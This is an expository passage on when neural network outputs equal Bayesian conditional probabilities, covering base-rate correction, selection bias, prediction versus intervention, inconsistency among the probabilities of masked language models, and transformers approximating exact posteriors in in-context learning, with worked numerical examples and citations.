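The two results concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues' argument requires inputs that can lie arbitrarily far along a line, and a sketch cannot, because an image has a limited range of brightness. A network that falls back on the class frequencies when shown a sketch of a dog acts much as a Bayesian would with an uninformative input, but the sketch is informative. In Kang and colleagues' set-up, the true P(y | x) is the same rule for training inputs and new ones, so the network's answer is cautious but wrong.

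### Whose probability is it?

Frequentists use probability only for how often things happen over many cases, and won't assign one to a hypothesis. They can accept the theorem because P(y | x) in the proof is the fraction of cases with input x that have the answer y. The prior probabilities in this literature are also frequencies. Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, defines them as the share of each class in the complete data set.

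Richard and Lippmann call the outputs Bayesian because Bayes' rule would give the same numbers. They contrast networks with conventional classifiers, which estimate the priors and the likelihoods separately and then combine them. For the illness, a conventional classifier would estimate how common it is and how often each symptom appears in the ill and the well, then combine these figures to get 0.88. Of 1,000 patients, about 73 have both symptoms and about 64 of those are ill, and a network can learn 0.88 from that proportion without holding a prior of 10% and revising it. An output that matches Bayes' rule is therefore not evidence that the network performs the calculation.

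The theorem also does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour when data are scarce. With only three feverish patients on record, the output with the lowest log loss was far from the doctor's posterior predictive. The same proof does make a posterior predictive the target under a different way of training, in which each training example is itself a small data set from a different task.

The frequentist reading is harder to apply to photographs because the same arrangement of pixels hardly ever occurs twice, so there is no group of identical photographs in which to count dogs. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* therefore interprets an output of 1/2 for "dog" as an approximation of the posterior under the process that generated the photographs and their labels, if somebody could write that process down. If there is no single such process, the output may not have a single correct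 value.

### Correcting for a different base rate

The conditional probabilities that training aims at depend on each class's base rate, its share of the training data. Bishop's example is a network that screens medical images for tumours. Tumours are rare, so a random sample would have to be very large to contain enough of them. It is easier to collect a set in which tumours are over-represented and correct the outputs afterwards.

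Suppose that half of the training images show a tumour, and that the network outputs 0.9 for a new image. The odds are 9 to 1, and the prior odds in the training set were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In a population where 1% of people have a tumour, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, so the probability is 1/12, about 0.08. The correction subtracts ln 99, about 4.60, from the raw score of every image, which is equivalent to lowering the output unit's bias by that amount.

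Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* derives the rule for any number of classes. The rule multiplies each output by the new base rate of its class, divides by the old one, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the outputs 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198, and rescaling the first gives 0.018/0.216, which is again about 0.08.

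They also handle the case where the new base rate is unknown. Their method starts with the training base rates, corrects the outputs for all the new cases, takes the average corrected output as a better estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with networks trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, the method estimated 14.7% on average. Correcting the outputs with this method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved using the true base rate.

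### How the cases were selected

The base-rate correction is valid only if the training cases were selected by class alone, so that ill patients in the training set have the same mix of symptoms as ill patients in the population, and likewise for well patients. Suppose 20% of ill people have no fever, but a hospital enrolled ill patients only if they had one and enrolled well patients at random. Every ill patient in its records has a fever, so a network minimizes log loss by outputting a probability of illness of 0 for anyone without one. The correction can't fix this because it multiplies the odds, which are already zero.

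A different kind of selection requires no correction. Suppose the hospital recorded every patient with a fever, ill or well, and nobody else. Among patients with both fever and chills, the proportion who are ill is still 88%, as in the population. But 47% of all the records belong to ill patients, compared with 10% in the population, and someone who noticed this gap might apply the correction, which would change the right answer, 0.88, to 0.47. To decide whether to apply it, one has to know how the records were selected, and one cannot tell that from the network's outputs.

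Training programs can also select cases, by training more often on the examples the network gets most wrong. Bishop warns against this trick, which was common at the time, because it changes the distribution of the training data and moves the target away from the correct probabilities.

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next word, so the target is how often writers continue that text with each word. These frequencies depend on what people choose to write down, so a popular mistake can appear more often than the truth. The theorem applies only while developers train on log loss, which they usually stop doing in the last stages of training.

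### Predicting is not intervening

Even with perfectly representative records, P(y | x) is the frequency of y among cases that have x, which may differ from the frequency that would result if somebody brought x about. For example, suppose a patient with fever and chills has an 88% chance of being ill, and one with chills alone has a 16% chance. Giving the first patient a drug that removes the fever doesn't reduce her chance of being ill to 16%, though changing the network's input from "fever" to "no fever" would change its output to 16%.

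*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a 1990s research project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In the records, patients with asthma died less often than the rest because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well. A network that fit these records perfectly would therefore give asthmatics a low risk, and someone who used its outputs to decide on admission would send home the patients who most needed care.

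More data would only make the network reproduce the pattern more precisely. The decision instead required the probability that an asthmatic would die if the hospital sent them home, and the records contained few such patients. The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers judged them too risky and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

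A prediction can also change the frequencies it describes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, then reserves it for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours live less long on average, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. If, for example, 40% of them survived six months with radiotherapy and 20% do without it, while 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive either way, the model still ranks the two groups correctly and the gap between them doubles. The model would then score better on a test of ranking than it did before, although its use had halved six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours.

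A calibration check would detect the change, because the model predicts that 40% will survive and only 20% do. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for simple cases like this one, that if a model stays calibrated after doctors start to act on it, it has not changed anyone's chances. If treatment decisions alter the outcomes, P(y | x) changes and the old probabilities become wrong. This also happens when the change is beneficial, so a loss of calibration does not by itself show harm.

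The same problem arises when a network's outputs become its own later inputs. Suppose that a network learns from the notes of doctors who could see a blood test that isn't recorded in the notes. In those notes, a prescription for antibiotics is evidence that the test was positive. If the network writes the prescription itself, nobody has seen a test, but its next prediction will still treat the prescription as evidence of infection. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and traces them to hidden factors, like the blood test, that influenced both the recorded actions and what followed. It proposes treating the network's own actions as interventions, so that the network can learn from their effects but doesn't count the actions themselves as evidence. Ordinary conditioning is safe when there is no such hidden factor.

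## Whether one network's many conditional probabilities fit a single joint distribution

The theorem about log loss applies to one prediction at a time. A Bayesian who has the joint table for illness, fever and chills can answer any question about the three propositions without contradicting herself, because all her answers come from the same eight numbers. A network has no such table and computes each answer separately, using the input for that question, so its answers may contradict one another.

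### Counting the free numbers

The joint distribution over three propositions has seven free numbers, since the eight entries must sum to 1. An autoregressive model predicts each item of a sequence from the items before it. For the patient, it supplies the probability of being ill, the probability of fever if ill and if well, and the probability of chills for each of the four combinations of illness and fever, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 numbers. Any seven numbers between 0 and 1 can be multiplied by the chain rule into a joint distribution, because none restricts the others.

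Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, make the same count for text. With a vocabulary of V words, each softmax has V − 1 free numbers. A sequence of L words has 1 + V + V² + … + V^(L−1) possible contexts for the next word. Multiplying the number of contexts by V − 1 gives V^L − 1, which is also the number of free numbers in the joint distribution over such sequences. A next-word model therefore defines exactly one joint distribution over texts of a given length, even if its weights are random. This follows from the form of the model, as does the fact that softmax outputs sum to 1, so it is not evidence that training has worked.

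A masked language model predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. To predict each of the three propositions from the other two, it needs four numbers per proposition, or 12 in all. A joint distribution over the propositions has only seven free numbers, so the 12 must satisfy five independent equations to fit one. If the model must also predict each proposition when one or both of the others are hidden, it needs 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 numbers per proposition, or 27 in all, and these must satisfy 20 equations. Ordinary network architectures don't enforce these equations. The excess grows with the length of the text. With a large vocabulary, predicting each word of an L-word text from all the others takes nearly L times as many free numbers as the joint distribution has.

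Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, give an example of the contradictions this allows. A sentence has two words, each of which is "yes" or "no", and a model gives these four probabilities:

P(second is yes) × P(first is yes | second is yes) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

P(first is yes) × P(second is yes | first is yes) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Both products are the probability of the sentence "yes yes". Each of the four numbers would be acceptable alone, but together they give the sentence a probability that depends on which word one starts with. No joint distribution fits all four, because "yes yes" cannot be more probable than a "yes" in first place, which has probability 0.1.

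### How much masked models contradict themselves

One can test for contradictions without knowing the true probabilities. Take the patients from the joint table, of whom 7.3% have both symptoms, 9.7% have only a fever, 9.7% have only chills and 73.3% have neither. Suppose we want to know how probable "both" is compared with "neither", using only the probability of each symptom given the other. One route adds the fever first and then the chills:

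(0.097 / 0.733) × (0.073 / 0.097) = 0.073 / 0.733, or about 0.10

The "fever only" figure cancels. If we add the chills first, the "chills only" figure cancels instead, and the result is the same. This holds for every joint distribution in which all four combinations are possible. If a network's answers give different results for the two orders, no joint distribution fits them.

Young and colleagues ran this test on RoBERTa, a masked language model. They took sentences from web text, such as one beginning "Brown cats are the most common type of pets", and used a different model to propose replacements for two neighbouring words. This gave sets of four phrases, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". The two routes through such a set involve eight of RoBERTa's probabilities, any seven of which determine what the eighth should be. Over 7,431 sets, the eighth probability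 differed from the required value by about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, so one was typically more than twice the other. In some cases the required value was above 1.

The researchers admit that their way of building the sets was "somewhat unprincipled". But Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, measured the same quantity on different text, with replacement words drawn from each model's own top 50 predictions, and found gaps of similar size:

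| Model | Young and colleagues, 7,431 neighbouring pairs | Sana and colleagues, 300 random sets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, base | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| BERT, base | | 0.64 |
| BERT, large | | 0.80 |
| ModernBERT, base | | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 (autoregressive) | | 0 |

The zero for GPT-2 is exact and follows from the counting argument. For the masked models, the evidence on how size affects the gap is mixed. In Young and colleagues' figures, the larger RoBERTa has a slightly narrower gap than the smaller one, but in Sana and colleagues' figures, the larger version of both RoBERTa and BERT has the wider gap. None of these models has more than 355 million parameters.

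Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, tested how closely a joint distribution can match BERT's predictions. They hid two words in each of 1,000 examples and computed BERT's prediction for each word given every possible choice of the other, which took more than 28,000 runs of the network per example. They then used an algorithm to search for the joint distribution whose conditional probabilities are closest to BERT's. The KL divergence between the two would have been zero if BERT's predictions were compatible with each other, but it was not. For neighbouring words in one data set, it was about 0.02 when averaged over the whole vocabulary, but 0.18 when the given word was the one actually in the sentence, which is the case that matters most.

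One of their examples hides "man" and "is" in the sentence "The man is at the casino". Given "man", BERT makes "was" about 16 times as probable as "is" (0.33 against 0.02). But it gives "man" a probability of 0.03 before "was" and only 0.00002 before "is". A joint distribution with all four of these conditional probabilities would have to make "is" about 90 times as probable as "was" in that position overall. This could be true only if other nouns favoured "is" overwhelmingly.

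Making the conditional probabilities compatible sometimes also made them more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss, so lower is better. For neighbouring words in the same data set, the conditional probabilities of the fitted joint distribution had a perplexity of 13.3, against 13.8 for BERT's own. In the other data set, BERT did better, with 4.9 against 5.3. The method also needs far too much memory for longer gaps, because the number of combinations it must store is the vocabulary size raised to the number of hidden words.

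Wagner and colleagues compared the two orders directly, as in their "yes yes" example, by hiding two neighbouring words in a real text and multiplying the probabilities once from left to right and once from right to left. Their texts were Wikipedia articles and about 2,000 news articles published after the models' training data ended. All seven masked models showed a statistically significant discrepancy on both sets of texts. However, the typical discrepancy was close to zero, and a test on tens of thousands of word pairs can make even small discrepancies significant. The test also detects only an overall bias in one direction, so a model with large errors that balance out would pass it. Wagner and colleagues report that larger masked models tended to be more consistent, though seven models are few to judge a trend by.

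The contradictions can change a model's answers. Young and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, to UL2-20B, a masked model with 20 billion parameters. They varied which other parts of the input they hid, in ways that should not change the best answer. Two such versions produced different answers 14% of the time on average. Accuracy usually improved when the researchers chose the answer that had the highest probability in any version, which suggests that each version draws on something the others do not.

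### Where the contradictions come from

Sana and colleagues call incompatibility an intrinsic result of how masked models are trained. That is too strong if it means that the training target itself is inconsistent. At the lowest possible log loss, every prediction equals a conditional frequency in the same source of text, and frequencies from one source are always consistent with each other. *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models* (Brooks, Calef and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem. A contradiction therefore shows that the network has not reached the minimum, and the size of the contradiction gives a rough measure of the error. Each route multiplies two ratios, so if the two routes differ by 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, at least one of the four ratios must be wrong by 0.2 or more on that scale.

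Brooks and colleagues also found that BERT's probabilities are close enough to compatible to be useful. They adapted a formula that is exact only for compatible probabilities and used it to fill gaps in text. It raised BERT's success rate at restoring two missing words from 26.4% to 28.8%, but the usual method worked better with RoBERTa.

The problem has returned with diffusion language models, which generate text by starting with every word hidden and revealing words step by step, in any order. If the words are revealed one at a time in a fixed order, the chain rule turns the network's predictions into a proper joint distribution, but a different order may give a different distribution. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, proves that all orders agree if and only if swapping two consecutive steps never changes the product of their probabilities. Kim also proves that a network with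 exactly correct predictions meets this condition, so people's habit of writing from left to right does not by itself make the orders disagree. According to *DUEL* (2026), the same trained network yields a different distribution for each policy for choosing which words to reveal. The probability of a text therefore depends on the policy as well as the network. It can also be hard to compute. *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that for models such as LLaDA, the exact probability of a text of n words would require a sum over about 2ⁿ partly hidden versions of it.

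Taguchi (2026) argues in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* that the difference between a text's left-to-right and right-to-left probabilities should not be read as a property of the text, such as a sign that its sentences describe causes and effects. If a model's predictions fit one joint distribution, the two probabilities are equal for every text. Taguchi computed the difference with two masked models for short passages and for every rearrangement of their sentences. The original arrangement typically ranked well below the middle with one model and just above the middle with the other. Because the passages were identical, the measurement mostly reflects how each model fails to be consistent.

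An autoregressive model always defines a single joint distribution, but two autoregressive models trained on the same text can define different ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on twenty years of neuroscience papers. Some learned to predict the words from first to last, some from last to first, and some in a fixed scrambled order. By the chain rule, the probability of a text does not depend on the order in which its words are predicted, so the three groups should have had the same perplexity. Forward models did slightly but consistently better than backward ones, by a margin that grew with model size, and scrambled models did much worse. The networks therefore give the same papers different probabilities, and at most one of them can be right.

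### What a joint distribution does not make easy

Some conditional probabilities are hard to compute even when one has the joint distribution. Suppose an autoregressive model predicts illness first, then fever, then chills, and we want P(ill | chills) for a patient whose temperature nobody has taken. The model does not output this probability. As with the joint table, we have to add up the probabilities with and without a fever, which gives 0.080/0.170, or about 0.47. With one unknown proposition there are two terms for each hypothesis, and every further unknown doubles the number of terms. For text the number grows much faster. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) counts V^k paths through k unknown words, where V is the vocabulary size. Computing the probability of a text's first word given its last, with ten words between them and a vocabulary of 50,000,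 would require adding up about 10⁴⁷ products for each candidate first word.

The same difficulty arises when somebody wants a model to write towards a given ending. Suppose the text must end in the word "love", an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025). Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities for the next word, which plays the part of the hypothesis, with the ending as the evidence:

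P(next word | text so far, ending) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(ending | text so far, next word)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The network supplies the first factor immediately. The second factor is a likelihood that depends on every possible continuation, as *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) explains. We can estimate it by having the model write many continuations and counting how many end in "love". This works for common endings, but an ending with a probability of one in a million will appear only about once in a million continuations.

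Some models have a faster method than adding up every path, but probably not all do. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows this with an artificial model built around a logical formula, such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)", with m true-or-false variables. The model writes a random value for each variable. If the values make the formula true, it ends the text there. Otherwise it writes one more symbol and then stops. Each next-symbol probability is easy to compute. But the probability that the text stops right after the m values is the fraction of all 2^m settings that make the formula true, so computing it exactly would give the number of solutions to the formula. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ settings to check. No known method counts solutions efficiently for every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

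Gregory Cooper had proved a similar result for belief networks in 1990. He showed that exact inference in them is NP-hard. An efficient method for all belief networks, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore also solve a large family of difficult problems, including deciding whether a logical formula has a solution.

This limits what a neural network can do in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. In a standard transformer of fixed size, the number of operations in a pass grows roughly with the square of the input length. If one such transformer could read a description of any belief network, along with some evidence, and always return the exact posterior, it would be an efficient method of the kind Cooper's result makes so unlikely. Writing out intermediate steps gives a language model more computation, but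 the same argument applies unless the number of steps can grow extremely fast.

The proof that log loss is lowest at the true conditional probabilities still holds, because it assumes that the network can represent them. For hard enough problems that assumption is false, and no amount of data or training will make it true. The same limit applies to any computer doing exact Bayesian inference, but it concerns the worst case. Exact inference is easy when the graph is a tree, like the one that connects illness to fever and chills, or when there are only a few variables. A network may therefore be exact, or very nearly so, on a family of manageable problems while failing on others.

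### Strings and propositions

The joint distribution that a language model is guaranteed to have is over sequences of tokens, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. The same text can correspond to several token sequences. For example, "unhappy" might be one token, or "un" followed by "happy". *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) explains that the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

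A network can assign different probabilities to strings that express the same proposition, such as "The patient is ill", "she is unwell" and "elle est malade". Suppose that after a certain case history, 3% of notes continue with "She is ill" and 1% with "She is not ill". These figures don't sum to 100%, because most notes continue in some other way. Their ratio of 3 to 1 is not the odds of illness, since doctors may seldom write that somebody is well. Adding up the probabilities of every wording of a statement would give the probability that a note asserts it, which can differ from the probability that it is true because notes can be wrong.

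Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether language models give impossible events a lower probability than unlikely ones. Under certain conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer". An explorer could conceivably issue a parking ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" often appears near "car". These results are consistent with the rules of probability for strings, which allow any two sentences to have any two probabilities whose sum is at most 1.

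When someone asks a language model "Given that she has a fever, is she ill?", the token probability of "yes" is conditional on the text of the question, not on the proposition that she has a fever. Suppose the same person also asks "Does she have a fever?" and "Is she ill with a fever?", and the probabilities of "yes" for the three questions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These are incoherent as probabilities of propositions, since P(ill | fever) × P(fever) would be 0.45, while P(ill and fever) is 0.1. They are still coherent as probabilities of strings, because the three questions are different beginnings of a text and, by the counting argument, an autoregressive model can give any probability to a continuation of each. For the same reason, the chain rule does not prevent a prediction from changing when someone shuffles the examples in a prompt.

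In CONTESTS, Wagner and colleagues tested eleven models that generate their answers from left to right, from the Flan-T5 and Llama 2 families, as well as the seven masked models. They told each one to fill in a gap in a passage. When both words were missing, a second symbol marked the other word as corrupted. Nine of the eleven showed a significant discrepancy between the two orders on the news articles, and all eleven did on Wikipedia. The typical discrepancy was also further from zero than in the masked models.

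This does not contradict the exact zero that Sana and colleagues found for GPT-2. They computed GPT-2's figures from its probabilities for whole sequences, whereas Wagner and colleagues compared answers to differently worded requests, which the rules of probability for strings do not require to be consistent with each other. Some of the discrepancy may also come from models misunderstanding the task, since the chat versions of Llama 2 were noticeably poor at predicting the missing words. Wagner and colleagues also report that autoregressive models become less consistent as they grow, but the evidence is weak because they tested few models. When they analysed each family separately, only Flan-T5 showed a significant effect of size.

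A network's answers to separate questions may still agree, because the people who wrote its training text were mostly describing the same world, and a good predictor of their words will learn much of the agreement among their descriptions. How closely the answers agree has to be measured. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this by checking recent models' probability judgments against the law of total probability.

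## Networks trained on problems whose exact Bayesian answer is known

The log-loss theorem identifies the outputs at which the loss is lowest. Checks against known answers show how close ordinary training comes to them.

### Judging which class a number came from

Richard and Lippmann ran such checks in 1991 alongside their proofs. Each network took a single number as input and estimated the probability that each class had produced it. In the harder of their two problems, each class was an even mixture of two bell curves, with centres at −4 and 2 for one class and at −2 and 4 for the other. The correct probability for either class therefore crosses 0.5 three times as the number increases. A network with 24 hidden sigmoid units and 4,000 training examples per class followed this curve well. Its accuracy fell when they cut the examples to 1,000 per class or the hidden units to four. The training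 did not force the outputs for the different classes to sum to 1, but the sums were close to 1.

They also tried two other kinds of network, and the three kinds differed most where data were scarce. There, networks built from bell-shaped units gave outputs near zero whatever the right probability, because each unit responds only to inputs near its centre. High-order polynomial networks behaved erratically, and the sigmoid network did best. All three had the same training target, so the differences must come from the kinds of function each tends to produce.

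The bell-curve examples in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* show that a network's accuracy depends heavily on where the data fall. When the curves are equally wide, the log odds are a straight line, which the network matched quickly. Doubling the width of the first curve changes the log odds to −0.375x² + 3x − 3.81. The second class is then more likely only between about 1.6 and 6.4. Above 6.4, the first class is more likely again because its curve is wider. The network had learned the lower boundary after 1,000 updates, and the errors that remained after 10,000 were mostly around the upper one.

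When the second curve was centred on 1 instead of 3, with the same two widths, the network came reasonably close to the exact answer after 1,000 updates. The exact answer has much the same shape in both cases, but the upper crossing is near 2.8 with the centre at 1, where about one sample in 18 lies above it, and near 6.4 with the centre at 3, where only about one in 2,000 does.

### How fixed weights can learn from examples

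In these experiments, every example comes from one process, so the network has only one set of conditional probabilities to learn. Training on many processes instead makes the target a posterior predictive. Take the doctor who doesn't know whether an illness causes a fever in 80% or 40% of patients. Suppose a programmer invents thousands of illnesses, half with each rate, and generates four patients for each. The network is given whether the first three patients have a fever, but not the illness's rate, and predicts whether the fourth does.

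Of 2,000 such sequences, 1,000 come from illnesses with the 80% rate, and about 512 of those begin with three fevers. About 64 of the other 1,000 also do. The fourth patient has a fever in about 410 of the 512 and 26 of the 64, or 436 of the 576 in total, a frequency of about 0.76. By the log-loss theorem, this frequency is the best output for an input of three fevers, and it is also the doctor's posterior predictive probability.

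The general argument is just as short. Let θ be the unknown that defines a task (here the fever rate), c the examples in the input, x a new case and y its answer. The theorem makes P(y | x, c) the target. If the earlier examples add nothing about y once we know θ, and x alone is no evidence about θ, the rules of probability give

P(y | x, c) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | c)

P(θ | c) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

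The sum runs over all values of θ and becomes an integral if θ is continuous. The second line is Bayes' rule for the k examples in the input. The prior P(θ) is how often the programmer drew each task.

A network can learn from examples after its weights stop changing, because the examples are part of the input and the network only has to give different outputs for different inputs. In the fever task, the right outputs are 0.41 after no fevers, 0.47 after one, 0.63 after two and 0.76 after three. A network with fixed weights that returns these four numbers behaves like a doctor revising her opinion. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes the training as a slow learning process that produces an update rule.

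The order of the three patients doesn't matter to the doctor because the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. A transformer usually receives a marker for each input position, so it can give different answers to "fever, fever, no fever" and "no fever, fever, fever". Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats such differences as the network's departures from the ideal predictor. The theorem still holds, because an order-dependent output has a higher loss than the posterior predictive.

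*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits a network's average squared error into a posterior variance and a "Bayes gap". The posterior variance is the error even a perfect Bayesian makes, because the examples don't determine which task they came from. The Bayes gap is the squared distance between the network's output and the Bayesian one. After three fevers, the true rate is 0.8 with probability 8/9 and 0.4 with probability 1/9, so the posterior variance is about 0.016. A network that outputs 0.70 instead of 0.756 adds a gap of about 0.003. Better training can reduce the gap but not the variance, which falls with more patients in the input. For a simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper limit on the gap that falls as the training sequences become longer and more numerous, down to a minimum set by the size of the network.

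### Four tasks with exact answers

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) directly measured the gap between networks' outputs and the exact Bayesian posterior. They trained small networks on four tasks that they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", where the exact posterior is easy to compute but there are too many possible versions of each task to memorise.

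One task uses bijections, codes that pair each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. Each sequence comes from a new random code and reveals its pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain unused, and 8! = 40,320 codes still fit, all equally probable. Equally many of these codes assign each unused output to the next input, so the posterior predictive is 1/8 for each unused output and 0 for the rest. Its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After only 11 pairs, 9 outputs remain and the entropy is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

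There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, and training used at most about ten million. On 2,000 new codes, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters produced outputs whose entropy differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. With eight options the exact entropy is 3 bits, but a network that spread its probability evenly over the wrong eight outputs would match it, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact answer. For inputs not yet seen in the sequence, the divergence was 0.0008 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is tiny compared with the exact entropy of 2.08 nats for eight options.

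This task is easier than the size of its hypothesis space suggests. A network can give the exact answer by ruling out the outputs already used and spreading its probability evenly over the others. Unlike the doctor with her two fever rates, it never has to weigh hypotheses that explain the evidence to different degrees.

Their task with hidden Markov models does require this weighing. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each step produces a visible symbol that depends on the state. Suppose a patient had an 88% chance of being ill yesterday, that the ill stay ill overnight with probability 0.7, and that the well fall ill with probability 0.05. Before any evidence arrives, today's probability is

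0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.62

If she has a fever today, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 8 and the probability becomes 0.93. If she doesn't, it multiplies them by 2/9 and the probability becomes 0.27. Repeating these two steps for each day is called the forward algorithm, and it gives the exact posterior.

Agarwal and colleagues used five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence began with a header that encoded newly drawn probabilities for how the state changes and which symbols it produces, so the network had to read the rules from its input and apply them. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits over the 20 steps used in training. Relabelling the hidden states, which leaves the process unchanged, did not change the error.

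In the regression task, the network receives six noisy points on a linear function of three inputs and predicts the output at a new point by giving a probability for each of 41 intervals. The transformer's KL divergence from the exact answer was 0.034 nats, about 40 times its divergence of 0.0008 nats for the codes. A plain multilayer network's divergence on the regression task was 0.22 nats. In the remaining task, recall, the network reads a list of cues and targets and then has to give the target for a cue. A perfect Bayesian would be certain of the answer, so recall tests memory more than the handling of uncertainty.

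Agarwal and colleagues specify that the posterior is over the task's variables, such as the code in use or the current hidden state, and not over the network's weights. They limit the claim to tasks that involve ruling out hypotheses or tracking a changing state step by step.

Some of their figures are inconsistent. For the hidden Markov task, they report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences between two sets of probabilities) of 0.018. Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to about 0.007 when the average divergence is that small. In their comparison of architectures, a transformer of nearly the same size has an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times the figure above. They attribute the difference to a "smaller parameter-matched model", but give its size as 2.7 million parameters, which is no smaller. The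 evidence that transformers come close to the exact posterior is good, but the smallest reported errors need an independent check.

### Which architectures succeed

Under the log-loss theorem, every architecture has the same target, but some get much closer to it than others. Agarwal and colleagues compared the transformer with an LSTM, Mamba and a plain multilayer network. The LSTM and Mamba, a newer design, read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Mamba has more flexible control over what enters and leaves the summary. The multilayer network received all the earlier items at once, as one long list.

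| Architecture | Codes: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain multilayer network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three "inference primitives": accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and looking up stored items by their content. On this account, the LSTM can do only the first, Mamba the first two, and the transformer all three. The account is plausible, since attention lets a transformer look back at any earlier item, while Mamba and the LSTM can use only what they have kept in their summary. But the comparison has only one task for each primitive, so the results that led to the account can't also confirm it. Mamba also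 scored 97.8% on recall, which is high for a network that supposedly can't look up items by content. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions describe what each network achieved under one training procedure, and that other starting weights or settings might narrow the differences.

They also tested the hidden Markov transformer on longer sequences than it had trained on. Its average error rose from 0.000075 bits over 20 steps to 0.0125 over 30 and 0.0288 over 50, while the plain network's error stayed near 0.4 bits. They conclude that the transformer learned a general step-by-step procedure, because its error grows smoothly with "no kink at the training boundary".

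Their averages suggest a sharper change, because if the first 20 steps kept their accuracy, the next ten must have had an average error of about 0.037 bits, some 500 times as large. The outputs remain close to the exact answer, so the network learned something that carries over to longer sequences, though with much less accuracy. The network needed attention in its last layers to do this. A version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50.

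### Earlier and more general Bayesian predictors

Agarwal and colleagues describe their paper as "the first empirical proof that neural sequence models can realize exact Bayesian posteriors". Two earlier papers, neither of which they cite, had compared trained networks with Bayesian answers. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained networks with memory on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents. Müller and colleagues' *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) showed that a transformer could approximate exact posterior predictions. Agarwal and colleagues add measurements in bits at every position, on tasks too numerous to memorise, for several architectures side by side. Despite the word "exact", their networks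 also only approximate the posterior, though very closely in the best cases.

Müller and colleagues wanted a practical tool for approximate Bayesian prediction. A user chooses a prior, and a program draws thousands of artificial data sets from it and trains a transformer to predict a held-out answer in each. Given a real data set and a new case, the transformer then returns an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single forward pass. The method needs only samples from the prior, which are often easy to generate even when the posterior is very hard to compute. Most of the computation happens once, during training, instead of being repeated for every data set. The approximation is still limited by what one forward pass can compute.

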